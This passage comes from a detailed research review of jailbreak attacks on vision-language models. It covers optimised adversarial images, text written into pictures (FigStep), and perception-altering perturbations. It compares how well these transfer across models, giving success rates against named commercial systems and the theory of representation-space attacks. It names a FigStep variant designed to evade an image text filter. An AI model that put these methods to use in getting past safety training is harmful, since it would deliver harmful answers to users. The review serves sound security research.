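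Three of the targets had been trained on additional data from one or both of two further collections. They scored about 15 per cent without an attack and between 40 and 60 per cent with the image, compared with about 87.5 per cent for the attacked model. This was roughly a third to three-fifths of the full effect, but cross-entropy, the other measure, fell only slightly. The targets had become much more likely to give harmful answers, though not particularly the answers on the list.

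Four other targets were later versions of the central model. The team continued training it on the same data and saved copies after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The image had less effect on each successive copy. After three passes the score was about 40 per cent, compared with a baseline of about 30. The team saw fluctuations of 10 points even without an attack, so the image may have had no effect by then.

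The last target was trained in two stages, starting with the projector alone, while the central model was trained in a single joint stage. The image had no effect on the two-stage model.

In the final experiment, the team pooled these nine models, set one aside as the target and optimised an image against one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with each increase in the number of models. The table lists these results with the earlier ones. Scores are Opus ratings in per cent, and most are approximate.

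| How the target differs from the central model | Score with no attack | Score with image made on the central model | Result with image made on the eight other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | 15 | 40–60 | near the ceiling |
| Three passes over the data instead of one | 30 | 40 | near the ceiling |
| Two training stages instead of one | – | no transfer | no transfer |

The near-ceiling results also serve as a control. When the surrogates were close enough to the target, the method produced transferable images and the judge registered them, so a broken test does not explain the failure with unrelated models. That was a possible concern because Carlini and colleagues had shown for text that a weak search can make a vulnerable model look robust.

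It is harder to say what an attacker could do with this result. The method calls for the weights of eight models closely related to the target, and nobody has those for GPT-4V. But if a company made its product by lightly training an open model further, the attacker has at least one close relative, the published original, and possibly several. It is unclear how close the models must be, since Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar" and can only point to examples.

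### The same parts, trained differently

The two-stage model has the same architecture as the central one, with the same encoder, the same original language model and a projector of the same design with the same random starting values. Only the order of training differed, and that was enough to stop image jailbreaks made on one model, or on eight, from working. Describing this as a failure under minor architectural changes is therefore inaccurate and understates the result.

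The difference in training might explain this. The language model receives the picture as F(V(image)), where V is the encoder, which is the same in both models, and F is the projector. Two-stage training first changes F alone, so the language model starts learning from the output of a partly trained projector. In one-stage training, it starts with a projector that is still close to random. The two pairs of projector and language model can end up equally good at describing pictures while using different vectors. On this account, an attacker who tunes an image until F(V(image)) has the intended effect on one language model will be giving the other an input it was not trained to interpret.

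Schaeffer and colleagues similarly conclude that the way a model passes visual information to its language model strongly affects transfer. Their other results are consistent with this. The attack still partly worked on the models trained with extra data, which had started from the same random projector and gone through similar training. The later copies had inherited the attacked projector, and the effect faded as training moved them away from it.

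The evidence for the projector in particular is weaker. It comes from one two-stage model whose language model also ended up with different weights, and that difference alone could have made the image fail. No experiment in the paper changed one and held the other fixed. The comparison does show that a list of components is a poor guide to transfer, since two VLMs can have the same encoder and language model on paper and still not share their weaknesses. This makes an older explanation of the results of Qi and colleagues seem incomplete. It had been suspected that transfer was strongest between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP because they had parts in common. Either those images relied on something cruder than a true jailbreak needs, or toxic continuations are easier to provoke.

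### An early-fusion model

Nearly all these results come from adapter-based VLMs. Early-fusion models may have more in common with one another. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this, in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They used Meta's Chameleon, then the only open family of early-fusion models.

Chameleon turns each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary. Gradients cannot pass through this discrete choice of tokens, so the team replaced it with a smooth approximation while optimising the image. They made images on the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 80 harmful requests. An image optimised on ten other requests raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2.5 to 72.5 per cent. It was about as universal on its own model as the images of 2023 were on theirs.

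But the team measured that figure with the approximation still in place. In a separate experiment, with one image per request, they fed the finished images to Chameleon in the ordinary way. The success rate fell from 70.0 per cent to zero for images made with one version of the approximation, and from 71.3 to 47.5 per cent for those made with the other. The model and its weights stayed the same, and only the path from pixels to tokens changed.

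For the test on other models the team used a larger Chameleon with 30 billion parameters and a LLaVA 1.6 built on Llama 3. For comparison they made text suffixes on the same surrogate by the method of Zou and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Each of six images | 0.0 | 10.0 |
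| Text suffix from 1 request | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| Text suffix from 10 requests | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Text suffix from 20 requests | 5.0 | 7.5 |

With 80 requests, the rise from 8.8 to 10.0 per cent is one extra answer, while the best text suffix raised the rate on the same model by 32.5 points. A suffix made from more requests did worse than no attack, so text transfer was erratic here too, but it did occur. Rando and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues before them, saw the difference between text and images within one test, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on other people's experiments for their evidence about text.

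It is less clear how much the zeros on the larger Chameleon mean. That model refused 98.8 per cent of the requests with or without an image, and the authors call the Chameleon family overly safe because it often refuses harmless requests too. Even the best suffix got only five answers out of 80. Three of the six images also came from the version of the approximation whose images had failed on Chameleon-7B itself when processed in the ordinary way. LLaVA 1.6 has no such approximation, so those images could be expected to fail there, and their failure is little evidence of differences between models. The other three images were a fairer test, and they did no better. Still, one surrogate and one close relative are a narrow basis for any claim about early fusion in general.

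### How far the negative result reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", only that they largely failed to find any despite serious efforts. Because they lacked computing power, they used only a simple form of optimisation that included nothing to favour images that would generalise to new models. They say a different method might have changed the findings significantly. Later attempts at transferable jailbreaks include *Align is not Enough* (2025), which optimises an image and a text suffix together, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026).

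The choice of targets also limits the result. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open models, nearly all with between 2 and 13 billion parameters. The images failed to transfer even though these models have weak safeguards, which strengthens the result in one respect, because a well-guarded model should be harder to jailbreak. But the authors mention GPT-4V, Claude 3 and Gemini as the reason for their concern and tested none of them. Of the year's four studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues tested a closed VLM, GPT-4V, and it used images from a single weak surrogate. Nobody in 2024 tested an image optimised against a large group of models on a closed model and published the success rate with a baseline.

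The failure to transfer concerns only optimised images. Chen and colleagues transferred such images to four open models, and on each one FigStep, an attack that puts readable content in the image, produced more harmful answers than the optimised images did.

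## Image attacks that did transfer: readable content and altered recognition

FigStep relies on the target model's ability to read and needs no surrogate, so the failure of optimised images to transfer is little evidence about whether FigStep will. Other attacks do use surrogate models, but only to make a VLM misdescribe a picture, and some of these have succeeded against closed commercial models at high rates. Neither result shows that one image can make many models answer many harmful requests.

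### Requests written into the picture

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, turned harmful requests into pictures of text and sent each one with a harmless-sounding typed instruction. They wrote 500 questions on ten forbidden topics, tried them on six open VLMs and judged the replies by hand. A question counted as answered if any of five tries succeeded. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

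| Target model | Question typed | FigStep | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 57.4 | 84.0 | 26.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (13B) | 45.4 | 88.2 | 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat (7B) | 23.8 | 82.6 | 58.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna (7B) | 50.6 | 68.0 | 17.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna (13B) | 83.4 | 85.2 | 1.8 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

CogVLM's gain of 78.8 points is the largest but the least informative, because its low baseline came mostly from trouble with questions that have no picture, rather than from caution. It often replied to typed questions that the image did not mention the subject. Much of the gain therefore reflects that it could process a question only when the question was shown as an image. The Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 provides better evidence, since the rate rose from about 5 to 77 per cent on the seven topics where its safety training held up best.

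Gong and colleagues also separated the picture from the wording, which few of the studies of optimised images had done. They used a smaller set of 50 questions and three of the models:

| What the model received | LLaVA 1.5 (13B) | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| FigStep's full wording, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Plain question as a picture | 0 | 26 | 4 |
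| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

Moving the same words from text to picture added 32, 60 and 82 points on the three models. But on two of them, a picture of the plain question did worse than typing it. An attacker therefore also had to phrase the request in a particular way, a detail the card in the cinema example left out for simplicity. Allowing five tries also helped the attack. On the first try, LLaVA answered 82 per cent of the questions and the other two models about 60 per cent.

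Gong and colleagues attribute the result to how developers assemble VLMs. Safety training teaches the language model to refuse certain typed requests, but the projector later supplies the same meaning in vectors that this training never covered. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, they found that the internal representations of harmless and forbidden questions separated clearly when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were shown as images. In CogVLM the representations overlapped in both cases, so the explanation does not obviously extend to that model.

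The attack also raised the rate on closed models, though by less, from 18 to 34 per cent on GPT-4V and from 28 to 48 per cent on GPT-4o. These figures come from the 50-question set, so the gains are eight and ten questions. OpenAI had described a tool that checks images for harmful text. A variant of FigStep designed to get past such a check reached 70 per cent on GPT-4V and 62 per cent on GPT-4o.

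*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was a larger test from the same month. It paired each of 1,680 questions with three pictures: a computer-generated illustration of the subject, the question's key phrase written as text, and both together. The paper tested the pictures on 12 open VLMs, with GPT-4 as the judge, and gave the fullest results for LLaVA 1.5. Nearly all the effect came from words the model could read: the 7-billion-parameter version answered 41.0 per cent of the questions without a picture, 45.4 with the illustration, 71.5 with the written phrase and 72.1 with both.

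That average combines two different groups of questions. Five of the 13 scenarios concern politics or legal, financial and health advice, where a model could fail simply by offering an opinion or leaving out a disclaimer. LLaVA's average failure rate on those five was already 88 per cent without a picture. On the other eight, which include violence, fraud and malware, adding a picture raised the average from 11 to 56 per cent.

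Liu and colleagues also noticed that some models seemed safe because they misread the image or replied off topic. IDEFICS, for example, produced irrelevant text. They therefore counted refusals separately, and found no model with both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate. So a low success rate for readable attacks may mean that the model reads images poorly, and a model with better vision but the same safety training could be more vulnerable.

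### Six newer models

By 2026, developers had had more than two years to respond. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six models they class as frontier VLMs, using requests from the HarmBench collection. Their four attacks hide the meaning of a request in coded symbols, altered scenes, altered lettering or picture riddles. Three language models judged each reply, and the team took the majority verdict, or the lowest score if there was no majority. A request generally counted as answered if the model fully complied in any of five attempts. For riddles, it counted if any combination of the prepared riddles succeeded.

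The team also made text versions of its attacks, and reran FigStep and the MM-SafetyBench pictures. The table gives a selection of the results, in per cent:

| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded symbols, as images | 8.2 | 40.9 | 14.5 | 97.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Equivalent code, as text | 5.7 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
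| Riddles, as images | 13.2 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 52.2 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
| Riddles, as text | 24.5 | 39.6 | – | 67.9 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| FigStep | 3.8 | 45.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, phrase and illustration | 6.1 | 11.5 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 44.6 | 60.8 |

With the coded symbols, Gemini 3 Flash answered almost every request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same company, answered about one in seven. All six models can read pictures, but their safeguards evidently differ a great deal.

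Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to the same intent expressed visually. They highlight Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered 40.9 per cent of requests coded as images and 10.7 per cent of those coded as text. With a single attempt per request, the figures were 15.1 and 4.4 per cent. The evidence is good for Claude Haiku, but on the other five models the difference ranges from 8.2 points higher for images to 0.6 points higher for text. The percentages are consistent with a set of 159 requests, which would make the 2.5-point difference on GPT-5.2 equal to four requests.

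For the riddles, by contrast, the text version succeeded more often than the picture version on all five models with both results, by 11 to 26 points. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the picture riddles being more ambiguous, and they found more misunderstandings among the replies. If so, the comparison measures how well a model decodes each format as well as how readily it refuses, and the same must be true of the coded symbols. Altered scenes succeeded more often than their text version on three models and less often on the other three. Whether images are a weak point therefore depends on the attack and the model.

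FigStep's results are just as uneven. It remained the most effective image attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, ahead of the four new ones, and its success rate was 49.1 per cent on the larger Qwen model but only 11.3 per cent on the smaller. The rates are mostly far below those of 2023, but the requests, judges and models all changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to better safety training alone. The main results also omit the success rate of the plain HarmBench requests, so the gain over that baseline is unknown.

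Whether any of this is transfer depends on whether the picture itself, or only the method, has to carry over from one model to another. Azulay and colleagues state that they did not study transferability. They attacked each model directly, and for the coded symbols each of the five attempts used a different encoding, so different pictures may have worked on different models. The method carried over, but each request still needed its own picture or set of pictures, like image Y in the grid.

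Many of the failures were again misunderstandings rather than refusals, and Azulay and colleagues expect such attacks to grow stronger as visual reasoning improves. They also found a countermeasure in a small classifier that checks only the model's answer, so it doesn't have to interpret the picture. It flagged most of the harmful replies to the coded symbols and rarely flagged refusals.

### Text jailbreaks on models that take images

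A VLM still contains a language model, so a jailbreak written for language models may work on it with no help from an image. Gong and colleagues compared the two routes on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4. They chose 150 questions, on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, that the model never answered when they were simply typed, which makes each rate below a gain over baseline as well. Figures are in per cent:

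| Attack | Illegal activity | Hate speech | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text suffix by the method of Zou and colleagues | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Best of five text methods | 52 | 22 | 54 |
| Optimised image by the method of Qi and colleagues | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| FigStep | 82 | 38 | 86 |

FigStep did best on every topic, but the best text method also beat the optimised image on every topic. JailBreakV, a 2024 benchmark, examined the question on a larger scale, with ten open VLMs. It found that text jailbreaks carried over from language models had high success rates, which it attributed to the way VLMs process text. Any image attack that includes a text jailbreak therefore needs a text-only baseline.

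### Changing what a model reports seeing

The other attacks that crossed between models have a different aim. The attacker makes small changes to a photograph, known as a perturbation, so that a VLM describes something that isn't there. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used public models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, as surrogates. In simplified form, their more successful version looks for the image x that maximises

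S(x) = f(x) · f(t)

where f is the surrogate's vision encoder and t is a picture of what the attacker wants the model to see. A limit on the pixel changes keeps x close to the original photograph. Unlike the formula for optimised jailbreaks, this one contains no harmful requests or wanted answers. It asks only that two pictures look alike to an encoder.

Success for Zhao and colleagues meant that the target model's description resembled a chosen sentence. They measured the resemblance with CLIP's text encoders, as a score on which even unrelated descriptions reach about 0.4, so only the rise over an unaltered photograph matters:

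| Target model | Unaltered photograph | Transferred image | After further queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Transfer was strong to UniDiffuser and almost absent to LLaVA. The values in the last column are higher throughout, but there the attacker kept adjusting the image based on the target's answers, so those were not pure transfer attacks. Even for descriptions, transfer between open models was inconsistent in 2023.

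Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested the idea on commercial chatbots. Images made on open surrogate models led Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to give a wrong description in 22 per cent of cases. The paper also reports success rates of 45 per cent on GPT-4V, 26 per cent on Bing Chat and 86 per cent on the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. These attacks transferred to closed models in a year when nobody had measured such a transfer for an optimised jailbreak. But a wrong description is an easy goal, since there are so many ways to misdescribe a picture. The same team also got images past Bard's detectors for faces and toxic pictures. This defeated a safeguard that screens the picture before the model answers, but not the model's own refusal.

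The strongest figures come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They altered 100 photographs to resemble chosen target pictures, using three versions of CLIP as surrogates, and the goal was stricter than Dong's: the description had to match the target. In one test, the commercial model captioned both the altered photograph and the target picture, and the attack succeeded if an automatic comparison gave the two captions a similarity above 0.3. In another, GPT-4o checked how many hand-picked keywords for the target appeared in the description. The results, in per cent:

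| Target model | Captions similar | More than half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | 53 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 54 | 13 |
| o1 | 94 | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 53 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 18 | 3 |

The "over 90 per cent" in the paper's title is the success rate on OpenAI's models under the loosest of these criteria. If the description has to contain every keyword, success on the same models falls to between 13 and 20 per cent. Li and colleagues also ran the older methods through the same test on GPT-4o, where the method of Zhao and colleagues scored 2 per cent and that of Dong and colleagues 9 per cent. Coincidental matches must be rare if an attack can score that low, so chance agreement does not explain the result.

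The Claude models were harder to mislead and more sensitive to how much the attacker could change the image. When Li and colleagues halved the limit on pixel changes, the attack's success rate fell from 95 to 82 per cent on GPT-4o and from 29 to 5 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens entirely in text, after the model has taken in the altered image.

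Two observations by Li and colleagues help explain why this kind of attack transfers between models. First, the version of the method that brought the altered photograph closest to the target picture on the surrogate models transferred worst. Zou and colleagues had similarly found that text suffixes transferred less well late in the optimisation. Second, successful perturbations were concentrated in details of the target object, while failed ones were spread almost evenly over the picture. Li and colleagues infer that commercial VLMs all rely on recognising the main objects in a scene, whatever their training data. Many models may therefore recognise a dog in an image that contains faint features of one, but there seems to be no equally common feature that makes models stop refusing.

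If that is right, altered recognition and readable content are less distinct than they seem, because the target model may be responding to something faintly present in the picture. But Zhao and colleagues saw no trace of the target's meaning in their perturbations, some of which also transferred. Visible structure probably helps transfer without being necessary for it.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) aims for a single perturbation that works across pictures, subject areas, models and tasks, which the paper calls "super transferability". As in research on classifiers, "universal" here means that the perturbation works across pictures, not across harmful requests. The attack targets CLIP encoders, which don't answer requests and so have no refusals to overcome. A perturbation could make every VLM built on CLIP misidentify pictures, for example by calling a beach a car park, without making any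 of them more willing to help with a crime.

Altered recognition can still be used for a jailbreak. Gong and colleagues made a version of FigStep whose text people could not see, by adjusting an image until MiniGPT-4's vision encoder represented it much like the original picture of text. On the three topics in the comparison above, it succeeded on 80, 38 and 80 per cent of the questions, almost as often as the visible text. The attack needed white-box access to the encoder, and the results are for the same model, so they are not evidence of transfer. Each image also carried only one request, so even if such images did transfer to closed models, they would not be universal jailbreaks.

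The table compares the attack types by the three properties. Universality across harmful requests does not apply to altered recognition, because those attacks involve no harmful request.

| Attack type | One image or text for many harmful requests | Success on models it was not made against | Needs a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised image jailbreak | Yes, on the surrogate | Little or none in tests up to 2024, except between near-identical models | Yes |
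| Readable-content jailbreak | Usually no; each request needs a new image | The method works on many models, at very uneven rates | No |
| Altered recognition of one picture | Does not apply | Yes, including closed models, at uneven rates | Yes |
| Altered recognition by one pattern on many pictures | Does not apply | Yes, according to its authors | Yes |
| Text jailbreak used on a VLM | Often | Often, but erratically | Only if optimised |

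## 2025: explanations of when jailbreaks transfer

In 2024 tests, optimised images hardly ever transferred between VLMs, whereas text suffixes sometimes transferred between language models. Schaeffer and colleagues guessed that this was because an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. Two papers from 2025 looked instead at how models represent inputs internally. One concerns VLMs directly, and the other tested only text models.

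### Too many possible images

The guess is based on how many more possible images there are than possible text suffixes. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^N suffixes of N tokens, which is roughly 10^100 for a vocabulary of 160,000 and a suffix of 20 tokens. The images in the 2024 study measured 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, which allows 256^(512 × 512 × 3), or roughly 10^2,000,000, possible images. A great number of these will jailbreak any given surrogate, and very few of those need to work on another model. An optimiser that stops at the first solution it reaches will therefore almost certainly stop at one that works only on the surrogate.

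This would explain why every VLM in the study was jailbroken so quickly, and why jailbreaking eight at once took no longer than jailbreaking one. Eight models impose only eight sets of conditions, which is few compared with the freedom available. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that adding surrogates is unlikely to be enough and that the optimisation may need constraints. Cui and colleagues' method adds one such constraint by favouring letters and shapes.

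The number of possible images cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also have a vast number to choose from and often transfer. A typical classifier takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so an attacker who may move each colour value by at most eight levels up or down still has about 10^185,000 possible perturbations. In the 2024 study, an image made on eight close relatives of the target transferred and an image made on eight unrelated models did not, although the number of possible images was the same. The number can therefore matter only in combination with some difference between the models.

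Evidence on whether restricting the image helps transfer is mixed. Qi and colleagues got their best transfer to LLaVA with the tightest limit on pixel changes, but Chen and colleagues got no real transfer with any of the limits they tried. Rando and colleagues attacked Chameleon, which restricts the image much more severely. With 1,024 tokens per picture and 16,384 possible tokens in the team's approximation, it allows at most about 10^4,300 distinct inputs. Their images still did not transfer, but the larger Chameleon refused so consistently that this result provides little evidence.

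All these limits leave an image attack far more freedom than a text suffix has. An image with only about 43 adjustable colour values would have as many possible versions as a 20-token suffix. None of these studies restricted images nearly that much.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish between data-space and representation-space attacks. A data-space attack changes the input that both models receive. In a representation-space attack, the attacker changes the vectors inside one model, then makes the same change inside another. They hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks do not unless the two models' representations happen to align. Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2024 study, proposed the hypothesis.

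The argument starts with a network A that produces a single number for each input x:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of H numbers by which the network represents x, and w is the readout, a list of weights that turns those numbers into the output. Suppose that network B holds the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its readout is Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel:

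(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

Both networks therefore give the same output for every x, including any x that an attacker has altered, so a data-space attack harms both equally.

Now let the attacker add a vector δ to the representation instead. The output of network A changes by w · δ. In network B the result is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ)

so the output changes by w · (Qδ). The two changes agree for every possible δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which means that both networks have the same readout. (The paper states this as the condition for any one attack to do equal harm. That is too strict, since a particular δ can do so by luck.)

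To see how much harm usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues take Q to be a random rotation or reflection and limit the length of δ to ε. The strongest attack on network A points along its readout, δ = εw/‖w‖, and does harm ε‖w‖. The same δ does harm εw · (Qw)/‖w‖ to network B. Dividing the second by the first gives the transfer ratio:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation turns w to a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² is 1/H on average. R is negative as often as it is positive, which means that half the time the attack pushes network B in the wrong direction. The average size of R and the chance of a large value are

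average |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

The 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models in the team's experiments have H = 4,096. The average |R| is then about 0.012, so network B typically receives little more than 1 per cent of the effect, in either direction. For t = 0.1 the bound is 2 · exp(−20.5), so the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is below 3 in a billion.

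Only the chance of a large R falls exponentially with the dimension, although Gupta and colleagues write that the magnitude of harm does. The average size of R falls as 1/√H, so going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions halves it, to about 0.006, while the bound for t = 0.1 drops to about 5 in 10^36. An attacker free to use a larger δ could make up for a small R, but not for one with the wrong sign.

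The model also explains why attacks optimised on groups of surrogates failed to transfer. In 4,096 dimensions, eight random directions are almost at right angles to one another. A δ along their sum keeps about 1/√8, or 35 per cent, of the full effect on each of the eight networks, but its direction is random relative to the readout of a ninth. Attacking eight networks at once is therefore fairly easy but doesn't help attack a ninth, as happened with the eight VLMs.

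### Tests on classifiers and language models

Unlike the two networks in the proof, real networks do not compute exactly the same function. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks also differ by more than a rotation, so they ran experiments on real models.

The researchers trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on a standard collection of tiny photographs, varying only the random starting values. They then searched for a single pattern that made a classifier assign 20 pictures from one class to another chosen class. When they added the pattern to the pixels, it worked on the other classifiers about as well as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. When they added it to a hidden layer's activations, it worked on the attacked classifiers but hardly at all on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Attacking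 up to seven classifiers together did not noticeably improve transfer.

The limits on the size of the pattern ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, as they often do, even the smallest limit let the attacker change each value by up to a quarter of its range. That could be enough to draw crude features of the target class, so some of the pixel attacks may have transferred because those features were visible in the image.

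For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are sets of freely adjustable vectors placed before the user's words. They optimised 80 such vectors to jailbreak one model, then fed them to other models of the same width. Across eight models in three groups, these soft prompts had almost no effect on any model except the one attacked. The method was unstable even on that model, which they say limits their conclusions. For the matching data-space attack, they cited the suffix results of Zou and colleagues and did not make suffixes on the same eight models.

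This comparison fits the conjecture about freedom just as well. Eighty adjustable vectors allow far more possibilities than 20 words, so the soft prompts may have failed either because they attacked representation space or because they were unconstrained.

A further experiment separates the two explanations better, because it gave the attack the same freedom as before and changed only how the models were related. The team fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 related models including the original. Soft prompts made on one of these models regularly worked on the others, often as well as they did on the model they were made on.

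The team also compared the models' internal vectors for the same text. One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was above 0.9 for every pair of the 13 related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. This result supports the view that alignment between models' vectors allows representation-space attacks to transfer, though the related models had much else in common.

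In their test on VLMs, Gupta and colleagues used text suffixes to attack 16 models from the Prismatic collection, which the 2024 study had also used. They optimised each suffix against two of the models, the surrogates, and tried it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent within a single attack, and seemed higher on models with the same language model as the surrogates. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

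These VLMs received no image during the test, so they acted as language models with further training, and it is unsurprising that the encoder hardly mattered. The test shows that the collection is not generally resistant to transfer, because text jailbreaks transferred between models of a kind on which image jailbreaks had failed. But transfer rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so attacking through a shared input does not guarantee transfer.

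### Is an image an input or a representation?

To apply the hypothesis to images, Gupta and colleagues regard text as a VLM's real data and an image as a disturbance of its internal activations, like a brain implant. On this view, an image jailbreak is a representation-space attack, which the hypothesis predicts will not transfer.

The proof does not support this step. In the proof, x is the input that both networks receive, which for two VLMs is the pixels. Each VLM then passes the altered picture through its own encoder and projector. If two VLMs differed only by a change of coordinates Q between the projector and the language model, the second VLM's projector would convert the altered picture into that model's own coordinates, and the attack would transfer perfectly. A rotation defeats an attack that inserts the same vectors into both models, but an image jailbreak sends both models the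 same picture, which each converts into different vectors.

The theory can explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer only if we also assume that two VLMs that treat ordinary images alike may respond quite differently to optimised ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the features VLMs extract from images as brittle and specific to each model. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what models learn and doesn't follow from the geometry.

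Their evidence comes from comparing how VLMs represented 100 ordinary pictures. At the projector's output, no two VLMs had similar representations. In the language model's final layer, the representations were highly similar among VLMs built from the same original language model. The team concludes that the projector prevents transfer. But if the language models can make representations of ordinary pictures similar despite different projectors, it is unclear why they would not do the same for an optimised picture. The comparison included no optimised pictures, so this question remains open.

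The team also bypassed the projector by directly optimising changes to its output vectors and inserting the result into other VLMs. These attacks did transfer. The paper's abstract explains this by alignment at the projector's output, but the comparison just described found no similar pairs there. If a representation-space attack needs alignment at the point where it enters, this one should have failed. Transfer may instead depend on related language models processing the inserted vectors similarly, even though their projectors would produce different vectors from the same picture. The attack was still not a transferable image. A user of a closed model can send it only a picture, and there may be no picture that produces the required vectors.

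Images that change what a model reports seeing are a more serious difficulty. They also enter as pixels and pass through each model's own encoder, yet Li and colleagues transferred them to closed commercial models at high rates. Gupta and colleagues note that some image attacks transfer, and list three ways these differ from the images in the 2024 study. Some contain meaningful content, some only provoke toxic language, and some aim at one specific output instead of working for many requests. They do not know which difference matters, but suggest that an image that overrides a model's refusals in general may be especially brittle, and so "more representation-space like". But if attacks are put in this class because they are brittle, the class no longer predicts which attacks will fail.

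The distinction is hardest to apply to early-fusion models. If text counts as data because it arrives as tokens, so do Chameleon's images, and jailbreak images should have had a reasonable chance of transferring from the smaller Chameleon to the larger, but they did not transfer. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two models represent images differently, but they did not measure whether this is so, and they list early fusion among the limitations of their work.

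The theory makes no clear prediction for early-fusion models without a visual vocabulary or an encoder, because their images are neither tokens nor the output of a projector attached later. This gap matters because, according to Gupta and colleagues, most very large frontier models are early-fusion. If image jailbreaks fail to transfer because each model's projector is peculiar to that model, a model that learned from images and text together may not have that protection.

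### Similar models have similar weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether one can predict which jailbreaks will transfer and between which models. They studied 20 open text models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They sampled ten answers to each input from every model, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and counted the jailbreak as a success if the highest score was at least 0.5.

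To compare two models, the team gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the vector each model computed for each prompt at about four-fifths of its depth. For every prompt they listed the 100 others with the closest vectors. The similarity of the two models is the overlap between their lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

Suppose each model lists four neighbours for one prompt: a, b, c and d for model A, and a, b, e and f for model B. Two neighbours are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The measure pools these counts over all prompts. With lists of 100, two models that had nothing in common would score about 0.005 by chance. A score of 0.5 means the models share two-thirds of their neighbours, and few of the real pairs exceeded it. Rotating all the vectors does not change the measure, because it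 depends only on the neighbours.

The team then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model predicts its success on a target. They used the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

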